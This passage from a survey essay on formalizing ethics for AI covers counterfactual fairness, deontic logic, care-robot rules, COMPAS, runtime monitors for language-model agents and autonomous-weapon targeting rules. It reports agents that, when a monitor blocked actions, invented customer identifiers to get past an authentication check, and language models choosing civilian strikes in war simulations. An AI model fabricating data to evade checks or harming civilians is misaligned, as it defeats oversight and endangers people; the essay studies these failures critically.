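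Silva defends the goal with the example of a business owner whose customers are prejudiced. The prejudice really does raise the owner's risk of defaulting on a loan, and a counterfactually fair prediction disregards that increase. Silva concedes that a loan may not help a borrower who can't repay it, but the harm depends on who bears the cost of failure, and governments or charities could share it. Silva also suggests that a lender could use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases and rank the rest by a counterfactually fair score. The screening would itself violate the property, since prejudice raises the risk it measures, though the proposal seems sensible.

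### Whether race is something one can change

Every version of the property relies on an equation in which race or sex is a variable that can be set to another value. Some critics think this misunderstands what race is. Kohler-Hausmann argued that causal counterfactuals are the wrong tool for detecting discrimination. Kasirzadeh and Smart report that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann later suggested replacing causal diagrams with diagrams of what constitutes a social category.

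The difference matters for the hiring model, whose first equation treats minority status and college rank as separate things joined by an arrow. If worse access to good colleges is part of belonging to this minority in this society, the arrow is a mistake. Asking what would have happened to the same woman without her ethnicity is then like asking how a chess game would have gone if one of the bishops had not been a chess piece.

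Kasirzadeh and Smart reach a similar conclusion by going through the main theories of race:

- *Biological essentialism* holds that races are natural kinds with inherited traits. One could then imagine changing the trait and keeping the person, but scientific evidence and philosophical argument have both undermined this view.
- *Racial scepticism* holds that there are no races, so there is nothing to change.
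- *Social constructivism* holds that history and relations of power created racial categories. Race is then real, but it isn't a trait that one can detach from a person's social position and vary by itself.

They conclude that counterfactual fairness may be committed to the discredited biological view.

Kusner and colleagues anticipated the objection and called it "counterproductive" to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat a change of race as shorthand for more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. Experimenters already make one of these changes when they randomly assign names to job applications to vary the race that employers perceive. Silva adds that some aspects of race may have effects even though race is complex.

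Kasirzadeh and Smart reply that people don't agree on what perceived race is either, so a modeller still has to choose a theory of race before running the experiment. That is true, but the objection seems too strong. An experiment that varies applicants' names can show that employers call back applicants with certain names less often, and people can act on that finding without settling what race is.

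However, the experiment leaves part of Kusner's answer unsupported. Changing the name on a finished application doesn't change the applicant's college or experience. It therefore tests for direct discrimination, which non-use already addresses, and doesn't support the claim that belonging to the minority lowered the rank of her college by five places. To defend that claim, a modeller would have to name the changes in the bundle, such as better-funded schools or admission without prejudice, and find evidence about the effect of each.

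Doing so would also meet much of the criticism. Kasirzadeh and Smart don't rule out counterfactuals, but they ask modellers to state which concept of race they are using, whom they consulted about it, which features they hold fixed and why. A property such as "the program would have hired her if her school had received the average level of funding" is narrower than counterfactual fairness, but it requires no theory of race. Economists can estimate the average effect of school funding, though the effect on a particular applicant still can't be observed.

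## Writing rules that have exceptions and can conflict

The properties in the previous sections apply the same way in every case, but many norms have exceptions. A carer should respect a patient's refusal of help unless the house is on fire. Anyone who writes such norms as formulas has to state the exceptions and make sure that two reasonable rules never require opposite actions.

### Duties, permissions and breaches

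*Deontic logic* adds an operator O to ordinary logic, where O(*φ*) means that *φ* is obligatory. T.V. and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, use the standard definitions of two related notions:

- *φ* is forbidden if its opposite is obligatory: F(*φ*) = O(not *φ*).
- *φ* is permitted if its opposite is not obligatory: P(*φ*) = not O(not *φ*).

In the standard theory, O(*φ*) is true if *φ* holds in every ideal world, meaning every course of events in which everyone does what they should. Adding operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until" lets the logic express duties that last or fall due later.

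The theory assumes that at least one ideal world exists, so it cannot consistently represent conflicting duties. If a robot must call an ambulance and must also not call one, it would have to both call and not call in every ideal world, which is impossible. The two duties therefore contradict each other, and because anything follows from a contradiction, the theory would also imply that the robot has every other duty, including a duty to harm people.

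Duties that arise from a breach cause a subtler problem, which the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described in 1963. Suppose that:

1. A robot must not leak its user's medical data.
2. It must be the case that, if the robot leaks nothing, it sends no breach notice, because a notice would alarm the user needlessly.
3. If it leaks data, it must send a breach notice.
4. It has leaked data.

No ideal world contains a leak, so none contains a notice. Statements 1 and 2 therefore forbid the notice, while statements 3 and 4 require it. Restating the second rule as "if the robot leaks nothing, a notice is forbidden", with the condition outside the duty, removes the contradiction. But the robot has leaked data, so the restated rule is vacuously true. Logicians have since developed deontic logics that avoid these problems. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) describes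 the LogiKEy framework, which lets a computer reason in several of them.

Exceptions are awkward to express in classical logic, where a new fact never cancels a conclusion. If the rule is "when someone falls, the robot must call for help", the robot must call even if the person who fell says no. *Defeasible* logics let new facts cancel conclusions. The alternative is to put the exception into the rule's condition, as in "when someone falls and accepts help". Hooker, in *Integrating Reasoning Systems for Trustworthy AI* (2024), argues that this is enough because a rule only has to state the result of reasoning about exceptions. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) also translates rules with exceptions into classical logic. Both papers' approaches suit rule writers who can list the exceptions in advance.

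### Rules for a care robot

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, propose a process with five stages:

1. List what the system can sense and do.
2. Turn general principles into rules about those capabilities.
3. Check the rules for conflicts and gaps.
4. Build the system so that it follows the rules.
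5. Verify that a model of the system obeys them.

If the developers can't complete a stage, even after returning to earlier ones, they cancel the project. Calinescu and colleagues count this as a good outcome.

Their example is a robot that helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. It can detect someone lying on the floor, respond to a smoke alarm, call emergency support and ask whether the user assents. In the second stage, ethicists, lawyers, engineers and users agree on rules. "Autonomy" is too abstract for a robot to check, so they let the user's assent stand for it. Three of the resulting rules are:

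- **R1.** At mealtime, inform the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, in which case remind them later.
- **R2.** When the smoke alarm sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- **R3.** When someone is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

Each "unless" introduces a *defeater*, a condition under which a rule no longer applies or requires a different response. A rule can have several defeaters, and if more than one applies, the outermost one determines the outcome.

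### When the smoke alarm follows a refusal

R2 and R3 conflict if a person falls, refuses help, and the smoke alarm then sounds. Let the fall happen at minute 0 and the alarm at minute *t*. R2 requires a call between *t* and *t* + 2. If R3 forbids calls until minute *b*, the robot can't obey both rules when the deadline comes before the ban ends:

*t* + 2 < *b*.

Calinescu and colleagues give two values for *b*. They list the ban as four minutes in their rules, but in their discussion they describe it as three minutes and place the conflict in alarms "within the next three minutes". The table shows results for both values and for the one-minute ban they propose as a repair.

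| Length of the ban | Alarms that make it impossible to obey both rules | Alarms that only force the robot to wait |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | Less than 2 minutes after the fall | 2 to 4 minutes after |
| 3 minutes | Less than 1 minute after the fall | 1 to 3 minutes after |
| 1 minute | None | Less than 1 minute after |

Whichever value is right, the rules therefore strictly conflict in fewer cases than their discussion suggests. If the alarm sounds three minutes into a four-minute ban, the robot can wait one minute and still meet the deadline, though the delay is still worse for a person in a burning house.

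The one-minute ban removes the conflict for alarms that follow the fall. But if the alarm sounds 90 seconds before the fall and the robot hasn't called yet, it has only 30 seconds left of its two minutes to call, and the refusal forbids calling for 60. The robot can avoid this conflict only by calling promptly after the alarm, which R2 doesn't require.

The repair also applies when there is no fire, so a person's refusal now prevents the robot from calling for only one minute instead of four. Ending the ban as soon as a smoke alarm sounds would also resolve the conflict, without shortening the ban in other cases. Both repairs would pass a conflict checker, so the developers have to choose between them on ethical grounds.

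In their description of the fourth stage, Calinescu and colleagues let the smoke alarm override a refusal. But the revised rules don't include this priority, so the robot would enforce different rules from the ones the tools had checked.

### Checking a set of rules

Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, present a tool that translates such rules into logic and uses a solver to look for four kinds of problem:

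- *Conflict*: in some situation, the robot can't obey every rule. In the worst case, which the paper calls a vacuous conflict, a rule's trigger leads to a violation in every situation.
- *Redundancy*: removing a rule would allow no new behaviour. "Call within five minutes of a smoke alarm" would add nothing to R2.
- *Insufficiency*: the rules allow something that the authors have listed as a concern. R1 lets the robot postpone a mealtime reminder, and no rule makes it deliver the reminder later, so a user could miss a meal.
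- *Over-restrictiveness*: the rules prevent something that the system is supposed to do. R3 forbids a call when the person doesn't assent, and an unconscious person can't assent.

Calinescu and colleagues fix the last problem by applying the ban only if the person is responsive and doesn't assent. Checking the wording of the rules thus led to a new requirement for the robot, which needs a way to tell whether someone is responsive, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for an answer.

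The third and fourth checks depend on lists that people supply. If nobody lists "the user misses a meal" as a concern, the tool won't report it. Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know when a set of rules and defeaters is sufficient, and call for formal criteria for when to stop adding more.

Reasonable evidence suggests that the checks find real mistakes. In a preliminary study, eight people, among them a lawyer, a doctor, an ethicist and a philosopher, wrote 233 rules with the researchers' help, and the tool found 40 problems. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) reports another conflict that the tool found, in which a patient withdraws consent to outdoor tracking while the system is monitoring their vital signs outdoors. Continuing would violate the updated consent and stopping would violate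 the duty to monitor, so the controller gets stuck.

The fifth stage compares the rules with a model of the robot. In the example, the engineers designed the robot to finish its current task before it responds to an emergency. The verifier returns a counterexample in which the user falls while the robot is fetching ingredients, and the robot calls for help after five minutes instead of four. A successful proof would show that the modelled robot calls for help in time once it has detected a fall, but not that its camera detects falls.

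### Ranking properties instead of listing exceptions

Drechsler and Plump give each ethical property in their program a priority instead of writing exceptions. For example, protecting life has priority 100, autonomy 70, truthfulness 50 and privacy 40. The program counts each possible action's violations at each priority level. It then compares two actions from the highest priority down and ranks higher the one with fewer violations at the first level where they differ.

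Suppose an attacker asks where someone is hiding. Telling the truth would endanger a life, while lying would violate only truthfulness, so the program lies. In the robot's case, calling during a fire would violate the user's autonomy, but not calling would endanger the user's life, so the program calls, although no rule mentions fires. The program still records the violation of autonomy. With a defeater, the autonomy rule wouldn't have applied, and the program would have recorded no violation.

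If two actions have the same violations at every level, the program reports that its ethical model doesn't rank either above the other. That would happen if two residents fell in different rooms and the robot could reach only one. A person can then decide, or the developers can add a property that distinguishes the cases.

Unlike a defeater, a ranking also covers cases its author didn't foresee, and it can decide them badly. Drechsler and Plump's example table makes non-discrimination a strict rule, and the program rejects any action that breaks a strict rule if an alternative doesn't. Protection of life has the highest priority number in that table but isn't strict, so the program would let someone die to avoid discriminating. Drechsler and Plump illustrate the strict rule with a case where the alternative is only a minor inconvenience. They offer the ranking as an illustration, not as the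 correct ethics, and note that a fixed order may be too rigid.

The program's rule against discrimination, like its rule against manipulation, relies on outside input, in this case a true-or-false field called "discriminate". For the hiring program that never reads ethnicity, someone who defines discrimination as a violation of non-use would enter "false", and someone who applies the four-fifths rule would enter "true". The ranking would process either value correctly.

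The same applies to the robot when there is no fire. It overrides the refusal if someone marks "not calling" as dangerous to life, and otherwise respects the refusal. Whoever sets that field decides how much risk a person may choose to take.

### What the proof about unmanned aircraft covers

Dennis, Fisher and colleagues applied a similar ranking to unmanned aircraft in *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*. Earlier systems for military aircraft used an "ethical governor" to veto any unethical plan. The researchers' program, Ethan, may instead violate an ethical concern if every other plan is worse. Ethan normally follows its programmer's plans, which the researchers assume are ethical. If those run out or fail, it requests new ones from a planner, each labelled with the concerns it might violate.

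In one scenario, the brakes fail as the aircraft lines up for take-off. Each concern has a rank from 1 to 4, where 4 is the most serious.

| Route | Risks | Most serious rank |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | Damage to the aircraft (1), hitting runway lights (2) | 2 |
| Turn right | Damage to the aircraft (1), hitting a person (3) | 3 |
| Go straight on | Hitting a manned aircraft (4) | 4 |

Ethan turns left because the worst risk on that route is less serious than the worst risk on any other route. *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016) uses a model checker to prove that the agent chooses, "to the best of its beliefs, the most ethical available plan".

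This guarantee about how the agent chooses holds for every combination of plans and beliefs in the model. It doesn't cover the planner, which might miss a safer route or fail to detect a person on the grass. The original prototype had no general planner, only code that returned ready-made plans for each scenario.

The guarantee also doesn't cover whether the ranking is correct. The program listing in the earlier paper reverses the ranks for this scenario, with 1 for the manned aircraft and 4 for damage to the agent's own aircraft. Under the paper's definition, an agent with those ranks would continue straight towards the manned aircraft, and a proof that it follows its ranking would still succeed. Dennis and colleagues report that their agent turned left, so the listing is probably a misprint.

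Ranking concerns also differs from setting the kind of duties Chisholm described, which take effect when an agent violates another duty. All the ranked concerns apply at once, and violating one doesn't create a new duty, such as reporting a collision. If the designers want the agent to report collisions, they have to add that requirement separately.

### A verdict on COMPAS from faulty formulas

T.V. and Rao combined deontic and temporal logic to test real systems, including the reoffending scores from COMPAS. They wrote five ethical properties as formulas and used a solver to check them against recorded data about defendants. COMPAS satisfied two and failed three, so they concluded that it is unethical, but the three formulas it failed don't support this conclusion.

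One of them should express that the system may not label people as likely reoffenders because of their race. The formula for each defendant is

not P(if *African-American*, then *labelled*).

By the definitions above, something is not permitted if its opposite is obligatory. An "if–then" statement is false only when the condition is true and the consequence is false. The formula therefore means

O(*African-American* and not *labelled*).

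This formula requires every defendant to be African-American and to have a low score. Any dataset with a white defendant violates it, whatever the software does. The formula against labelling people who have no previous offences has the same flaw, because it requires that nobody has any previous offences.

The third formula should require the system to assess people without using sensitive attributes. Instead, it requires everyone who isn't African-American to be "assessed", and the data column for "assessed" records whether the person reoffended. COMPAS fails this test because some defendants who aren't African-American did not reoffend.

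The requirement that race make no difference to the label involves comparing two runs, so a formula about one defendant at a time can't express it.

One of the paper's properties for a loan system requires it to approve or not approve each application. Every system satisfies this, even one that is switched off. The paper's theorems about ethical AI in general depend on similarly doubtful axioms. One is that any system with an added explanation tool is ethical, and another is that every ethical system is always fair. Together they imply that adding an explanation tool to a lender's software would make it permanently fair.

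### Enforcing rules on language-model agents

A *language-model agent* is a language model that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as changing a customer's booking. Nobody can yet prove that a large model will obey a rule, so most researchers try to enforce rules from outside the model. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing such rules.

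One difficulty is writing the formal rule correctly. On a benchmark for translating descriptions of planning problems into a formal language, 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations were grammatically valid, but only 24.8% had the right meaning. The best specially trained model got the meaning right 34.2% of the time. Newer models may well do better than GPT-4o, which dates from 2024, but the gap shows why a translation that passes a grammar check still needs review.

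Once a rule exists, a monitor can check each action before the agent carries it out. This works well for single actions and short sequences. One system, AgentSpec, prevented more than 90% of unsafe executions by coding agents and took milliseconds to check each rule. Another, Agent-C, steers the model towards compliant actions as it generates them. In retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised GPT-5's compliance from 83.7% to 100%, and the model's task score rose from 66.1% to 70.6%.

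Blocking bad actions doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task correctly. In a study of two smaller open-weight models on customer-service tasks, a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one action, the agents tried others, such as inventing customer identifiers to get past an authentication check. Agent-C may have avoided this outcome because it replaces forbidden actions with compliant ones, though the studies used different models.

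The evidence behind these numbers is weak. Dantas and colleagues rated the review's nine main claims on a scale from medical research and gave seven of them the lowest rating, "very low", which means the true figure probably differs substantially from the reported one. Each of the seven rests on one or two studies in narrow settings. A repeat search also found ten earlier studies that appeared eligible but that the first search had missed.

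The rules in these studies mostly concern the order of actions and the use of software tools, such as "authenticate the customer before opening the account". A monitor can check such a rule from the agent's log. To enforce R3 on a chatbot that advises patients, the monitor would have to decide from a conversation whether "I suppose so" counts as assent. Another language model could judge this, but the guarantee would depend on how often that model is right.

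## Writing rules of engagement for weapons

*Rules of engagement* are orders from a military authority that set out when, where and against whom troops may start or continue fighting. Like the care robot's rules, they consist of conditions and exceptions, so engineers have tried to build them into autonomous weapons. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) discusses the US Defense Department's definition of such a weapon as, roughly, one that can choose and attack targets without further action by an operator once activated. The definition covers landmines and missile interceptors that have existed for decades, as well as new drones.

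### The law above the rules

Rules of engagement must comply with the laws of war, the treaties and customs that bind every side in a conflict. A commander may issue rules that are stricter than the law, for example by banning all attacks near a town, but not looser ones. Four principles matter most when choosing targets:

- *Necessity*: an attack must offer a military advantage.
- *Distinction*: attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects. Civilians are off limits, and so are soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight.
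- *Proportionality*: an attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage.
- *Precautions*: attackers must do what is feasible to verify the target and reduce civilian harm, and must call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

The exact wording matters to anyone who formalizes these principles. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes proportionality as avoiding more force than the military objective requires, which differs from the legal test. The smallest bomb that can destroy a truck may also kill thirty people in a bus beside it, so the attack would pass the paper's test but could still fail the legal one. The paper also treats deliberate efforts to reduce civilian casualties as going beyond the law, although the duty to take precautions already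 requires much of this.

### The ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, developed the best-known design for a weapon that follows such rules in the 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*. An *ethical governor* sits between the software that proposes an attack and the weapon itself. With *s* for the situation as the weapon's sensors and data describe it, the test is

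permission to fire in *s* ⇔ (*s* violates no prohibition) and (some obligation requires force in *s*).

The prohibitions come from the laws of war and the rules of engagement, and the obligations come from the mission's orders. The weapon holds fire by default because an obligation must also require the attack. A governor that checked only prohibitions would allow any attack that nobody had thought to forbid.

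If an attack passes this test, the governor estimates the harm to civilians and searches for a weapon and a release point that would reduce it. It allows more harm when people have assigned the target a higher military necessity. If no option is acceptable, it vetoes the attack.

In one of Arkin's simulated scenarios, a drone finds enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery. The governor blocks the attack because the rules protect the site, and a map is enough to establish that the soldiers are there.

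### A convoy beside a hospital

Another of Arkin's scenarios, which Arkin and colleagues reuse in later work, is harder. A drone may attack groups of enemy soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside zones that the mission's planners have marked. It finds an enemy convoy in one of these zones. A hospital is a short distance to the west, an apartment building that may be full of people is to the north, and a parked taxi is directly to the south.

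One way to write the rules for this mission is:

for every situation *s*: if the drone fires in *s*, then *zone*(*s*) and *enemy*(*s*) and not *excessive*(*s*) and not *avoidable*(*s*).

"Avoidable" means that another feasible attack would achieve the same result with less harm to civilians. The conditions differ in how the software gets their values:

| Condition | Type | Source of the value |
|---|---|---|
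| The target is inside a permitted zone | Measured | Navigation data and the coordinates in the orders |
| The vehicles are an enemy convoy | Perceived | A classifier that interprets camera and radar images |
| The taxi is empty | Perceived | The same sensors, which may not see inside |
| The harm would not be excessive | Evaluative | A judgement that weighs civilian harm against military advantage |
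| No feasible attack would do less harm | Partly evaluative | A search, once someone has defined "feasible" and estimated the harm |

The formula is a one-run property, like the ban on lending to minors. The zone condition is the easiest to prove. If the drone's estimate of its position can be off by up to 15 metres, engineers can shrink the zone by 15 metres on every side. The proof then covers that error, but not false navigation signals sent by an enemy.

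A drone that never fires satisfies the whole formula vacuously, so engineers also have to show that it can fire in at least one lawful situation.

### A correct proof about a label

A verifier can check conditions that depend on perception only against the classifier's output. For a weapon that may attack individual combatants, the norm is "never attack anyone who is not a combatant", but the provable property is "never attack anyone the classifier has not labelled a combatant".

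These can differ greatly even when the classifier is accurate. For example, an area might have 10,000 people, of whom 2% are combatants, and a classifier that correctly identifies 99% of combatants and 99% of civilians.

| | Combatants | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| People present | 200 | 9,800 |
| Labelled "combatant" | 198 | 98 |

Of the 296 people labelled combatants, 98 are civilians, or 33%. The weapon could attack all of them without violating the proved property.

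The share of civilians among those labelled combatants depends heavily on what proportion of the people present are combatants. If 10% were combatants, the share would be about 8%. If 2% were combatants, getting the share below 5% would require the classifier to mislabel only about one civilian in a thousand.

Requiring two sensors to agree may help less than their separate error rates suggest, because their errors are unlikely to be independent. For example, a farmer carrying a long tool may look armed in both an ordinary and an infrared image. If the errors were independent, only one civilian in 10,000 would be mislabelled by both sensors, and about 0.5% of the people labelled combatants would be civilians. An enemy also has reason to look like a civilian, so accuracy on test images may not carry over to a battlefield.

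The same arithmetic applies to a soldier who is right 99% of the time. But a soldier can wait, shout a warning or ask a local. The law requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. An engineer could approximate that rule with a confidence threshold, but someone would have to decide how much doubt is enough to treat a person as a civilian.

### Turning "excessive" into a number

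The evaluative conditions become computable if a commander replaces "not excessive" with a limit on expected civilian deaths. Suppose the limit is five and the drone has three options, with invented numbers:

| Option | Expected civilian deaths | Chance of destroying the convoy |
|---|---|---|
| Aim at the middle of the convoy | 6 | 95% |
| Aim at its southern end | 1.5 | 80% |
| Wait until it has left the area | 0 | 40% |

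The software would reject the first option and allow the other two. A verifier could prove that, by the software's own estimates, no attack exceeds the limit.

However, the limit leaves out half of the legal comparison because the formula has no term for military advantage. Six deaths might not be excessive if the convoy is carrying rockets about to be fired at a city, while 1.5 probably would be if it is carrying laundry. The formula applies the same limit in both cases.

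An average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. An expected 1.5 deaths could mean one or two people who are almost certainly in the taxi, or a 1% chance of hitting the hospital and killing 150. Twenty attacks with four expected deaths each would all pass individually, but together they would kill about 80 people.

The limit isn't enough to satisfy the duty of precaution either. An attack with 4.9 expected deaths passes even if another would achieve the same objective with 0.5. Adding a search for the least harmful option fixes this, but someone must decide whether an 80% chance of success counts as equivalent to a 95% chance.

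Arkin's sliding scale is closer to the law because it allows more harm for more important targets. But someone still has to set its limits before the mission, without knowing what the drone will find.

Armed forces have also used casualty numbers to determine who must decide whether a strike goes ahead. Marc Garlasco, a former chief of high-value targeting at the Pentagon, has said that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq a strike expected to kill 30 or more civilians needed approval from the defense secretary or the president. Software can enforce a threshold like that and leave the official to judge whether the expected casualties are excessive.

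### A logical limit and how to avoid it

Englert, Siebert and Ziegler, in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014), argue that some moral choices are beyond any algorithm, even with perfect information. A simple version of the argument runs as follows:

1. A robot finds a device that is running a computer program. If the program ever finishes, the device will kill many people. Switching the device off will kill one person.
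2. The robot should switch it off if the program would finish, and leave it alone if it would run forever.
3. A robot that chose correctly for every possible program could therefore determine whether any program finishes.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

Englert and colleagues admit that their scenario is artificial. The result also depends on programs that may use unlimited memory. A program with *N* bits of memory can be in at most 2^*N* states, so after that many steps it has either finished or started to repeat. A computer can easily check the roughly one million steps this takes with 20 bits, but with 100 bits it takes about 10³⁰ steps, so the question still has an answer but checking that many steps would take too long.

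Designers can avoid the problem by restricting the programs they use or by setting a time limit and a default. A weapon that holds fire unless its software has established that the rules allow firing can obey any prohibition on firing. But this default doesn't resolve the robot's dilemma, because doing nothing may also kill people. The theorem has little bearing on the convoy, where the difficulty is seeing who is there and judging what is excessive.

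### Proving a mission plan

Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School have applied such restrictions to missions for unmanned vehicles. Brutzman, Blais and colleagues (2022) report in *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* that they first tried to check missions in the programming language Prolog, but rejected it as potentially undecidable. They now use dialects of OWL, a language for describing categories and the relations between them. They also used to restrict loops in mission plans, but now allow them if each has a time limit.

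A mission in their system is a flow chart of goals. Each goal has up to three exits: it succeeds, it fails permanently, or the vehicle detects that continuing would violate a constraint. The third exit often leads to a different next goal than failure does, such as asking a human commander before using lethal force.

The mission's authors also state which goals each vehicle can carry out and which violations it can recognize in advance. The system can then prove that:

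- the vehicles are capable of completing the goals;
- no path through the mission violates a constraint;
- at least some paths might achieve the goals.

The last check guards against vacuous proofs.

These proofs cover only the plan. Brutzman and colleagues do not define what counts as an imminent violation, and they assume that the robot can interpret its situation well enough to recognize one. For the convoy, the plan might state that "this drone can identify excessive harm", and the proof would use that as a premise. Brutzman and colleagues also assume that the mission plan has already resolved any conflict between ethical priorities.

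Another difficulty is that OWL treats missing information as unknown instead of false. If a rule requires every mission to have a vehicle that can recognize protected sites, and a plan lists no such vehicle, OWL software may conclude that an unnamed one exists. An engineer would want an error message instead. Brutzman and colleagues are exploring another language, SHACL, to avoid this problem.

### DARPA's attempt to score weapons

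DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, is trying to measure compliance rather than prove it. Its *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) invited proposals for a 24-month programme to develop benchmarks that rate both how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how well an autonomous weapon handles it. It suggested "autonomy readiness levels", modelled on the scale engineers use to rate a technology's maturity.

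DARPA set three criteria for the benchmarks. *Coverage* is the share of scenarios and systems that a benchmark can evaluate. *Repeatability* measures how much the score changes when the scenario changes slightly. *Compactness* is the smallest number of dimensions that preserves 90% of the coverage. Repeatability is a tricky goal because a small change, such as a passenger getting into the taxi, can rightly change the verdict.

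In DARPA-funded work, Arkin and colleagues propose a score with a number and an optional letter. A 0 means the planned use is illegal, and a 1 means minimal compliance with the law, as defined by a military lawyer. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements over that minimum. Letters mark abilities beyond what the law requires, such as "A" for deliberately reducing civilian harm.

To compute the score, they start from the claim that the weapon acts ethically and split it into smaller claims until each one can be supported by something observable. They then simulate many variations of a scenario such as the convoy and record what the weapon does. They don't explain what it would mean to comply with the law 20% better than the minimum. The lawyer who defines the minimum still decides what is excessive.

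The programme also largely sets aside perception. DARPA acknowledges that synthetic images can't fully reproduce real sensor data, and says it wants to measure how weapons reason about ethical situations rather than how well they detect objects. A good score would therefore be weak evidence that a weapon can distinguish a combatant from a civilian.

In December 2024, DARPA (2024) named seven contractors for its ASIMOV programme, including Lockheed Martin, Saab and the University of New South Wales. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible". The programme's 24 months should be nearly over by late 2026, but its page, DARPA's *ASIMOV*, lists only its aims. Arkin and colleagues describe their method but report no score for any weapon.

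### Language models and targeting rules

Armed forces are also adopting language models to help plan operations. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested how well such models follow the law by running 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1 acted as nations at war.

All three models attacked civilian objects, with breach rates ranging from 16.7% to 66.7%. LLaMA chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and Gemini 0.90. The models also chose more harmful actions as a crisis went on, with the average simulated civilian casualty figure rising from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

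These were general-purpose models, and newer ones have since replaced them. Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. But the results show that a model's choices can violate the principle of distinction even when every camera and classifier works correctly.

*A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration* (Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) describes giving language models explicit rules for directing simulated drones and ground robots at a military checkpoint with four gates. There are ten rules of engagement and 20 rules about procedures and equipment. Some rules depend mostly on measurement, such as the rule against pursuing people outside the perimeter without authorization. Others require perception or judgement, such as the rule against using lethal force unless sensors confirm "hostile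 intent".

For each command, the software finds the three rules whose wording most resembles it and gives them to the model. The model proposes actions, and a "judge" checks them. The judge is the same model with different instructions, so it may well make the same mistakes. The rule about lethal force also isn't guaranteed to be among the three.

Solanki and colleagues gave the same ten commands to four small open models. The judge's verdicts, which allowed minor deviations, imply these results:

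| Model | Successful missions out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 9 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2 |

Under a stricter standard that required every action to be exactly right, LLaMA fell to seven, while Gemma stayed at ten. But Gemma's F1-score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.95 for judging mission outcomes, so at least one of its verdicts was wrong.

Ten successes are also compatible with a high failure rate. The commands weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, the formula for clean draws would only rule out failure rates above 26%. The explicit test of a forbidden order was "Send all assets to the east gate immediately", which breaks a rule about keeping every gate covered. None of the commands asked for lethal force, so the experiment is better evidence about guarding gates than about using force.

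The rules contain the kind of conflict that a tool like LEGOS-SLEEC can look for. When an unknown vehicle approaches, one rule requires the system to identify it and then warn the occupants. Another limits the system to observing and reporting if it suspects that civilians are present, as they often would be in an unknown car. Both rules have "high" priority, so the priorities don't determine whether the system should give the warning.

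### Whether machines should make these judgements

Arkin argues that autonomous weapons could eventually comply with the laws of war better than soldiers do. A robot needn't protect itself, so it can hold fire when the target is uncertain. It feels no fear or anger, can combine information from many sensors, and can record what everyone around it does. On this view, robots should be compared with soldiers as they actually behave. Arkin cites a 2006 survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq, in which about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property.

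The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, argued the opposing case in its 2021 position on autonomous weapons. It holds that the law requires people to judge each attack in its context, and that they can't do this properly if they launch a weapon without knowing what it will hit, when or where. The committee also considers it ethically unacceptable to leave decisions about killing people to sensors and software.

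Arkin's claim is about results, so evidence could support it, but neither ASIMOV nor the language-model tests have provided any yet. Better classifiers would weaken part of the Red Cross's case, because much of the danger comes from misidentifying people, but they wouldn't resolve its ethical objection or determine how much harm is excessive.

The Red Cross's proposals are easier to formalize than Arkin's. The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. For the rest, it wants human supervision and limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. It also suggests allowing them only where no civilians are present, which would rule out the attack on the convoy. A verifier could check the limits on area and duration with little need for perception. These limits are meant to keep the situation close to the one that a person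 judged before launch.

The two approaches can also be combined: a commander could decide whether to attack, and a software governor could veto the attack. The governor would then block some unlawful attacks without having the authority to approve any, although commanders might come to treat the absence of a veto as approval.

### The UN talks and American policy

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. At the latest conference, which ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, around 100 countries supported binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*).

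The dispute centred on a few words. In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026), who works for a group that favours a treaty, describes a late draft that would have committed countries to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. In the final text, countries agreed to "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding.

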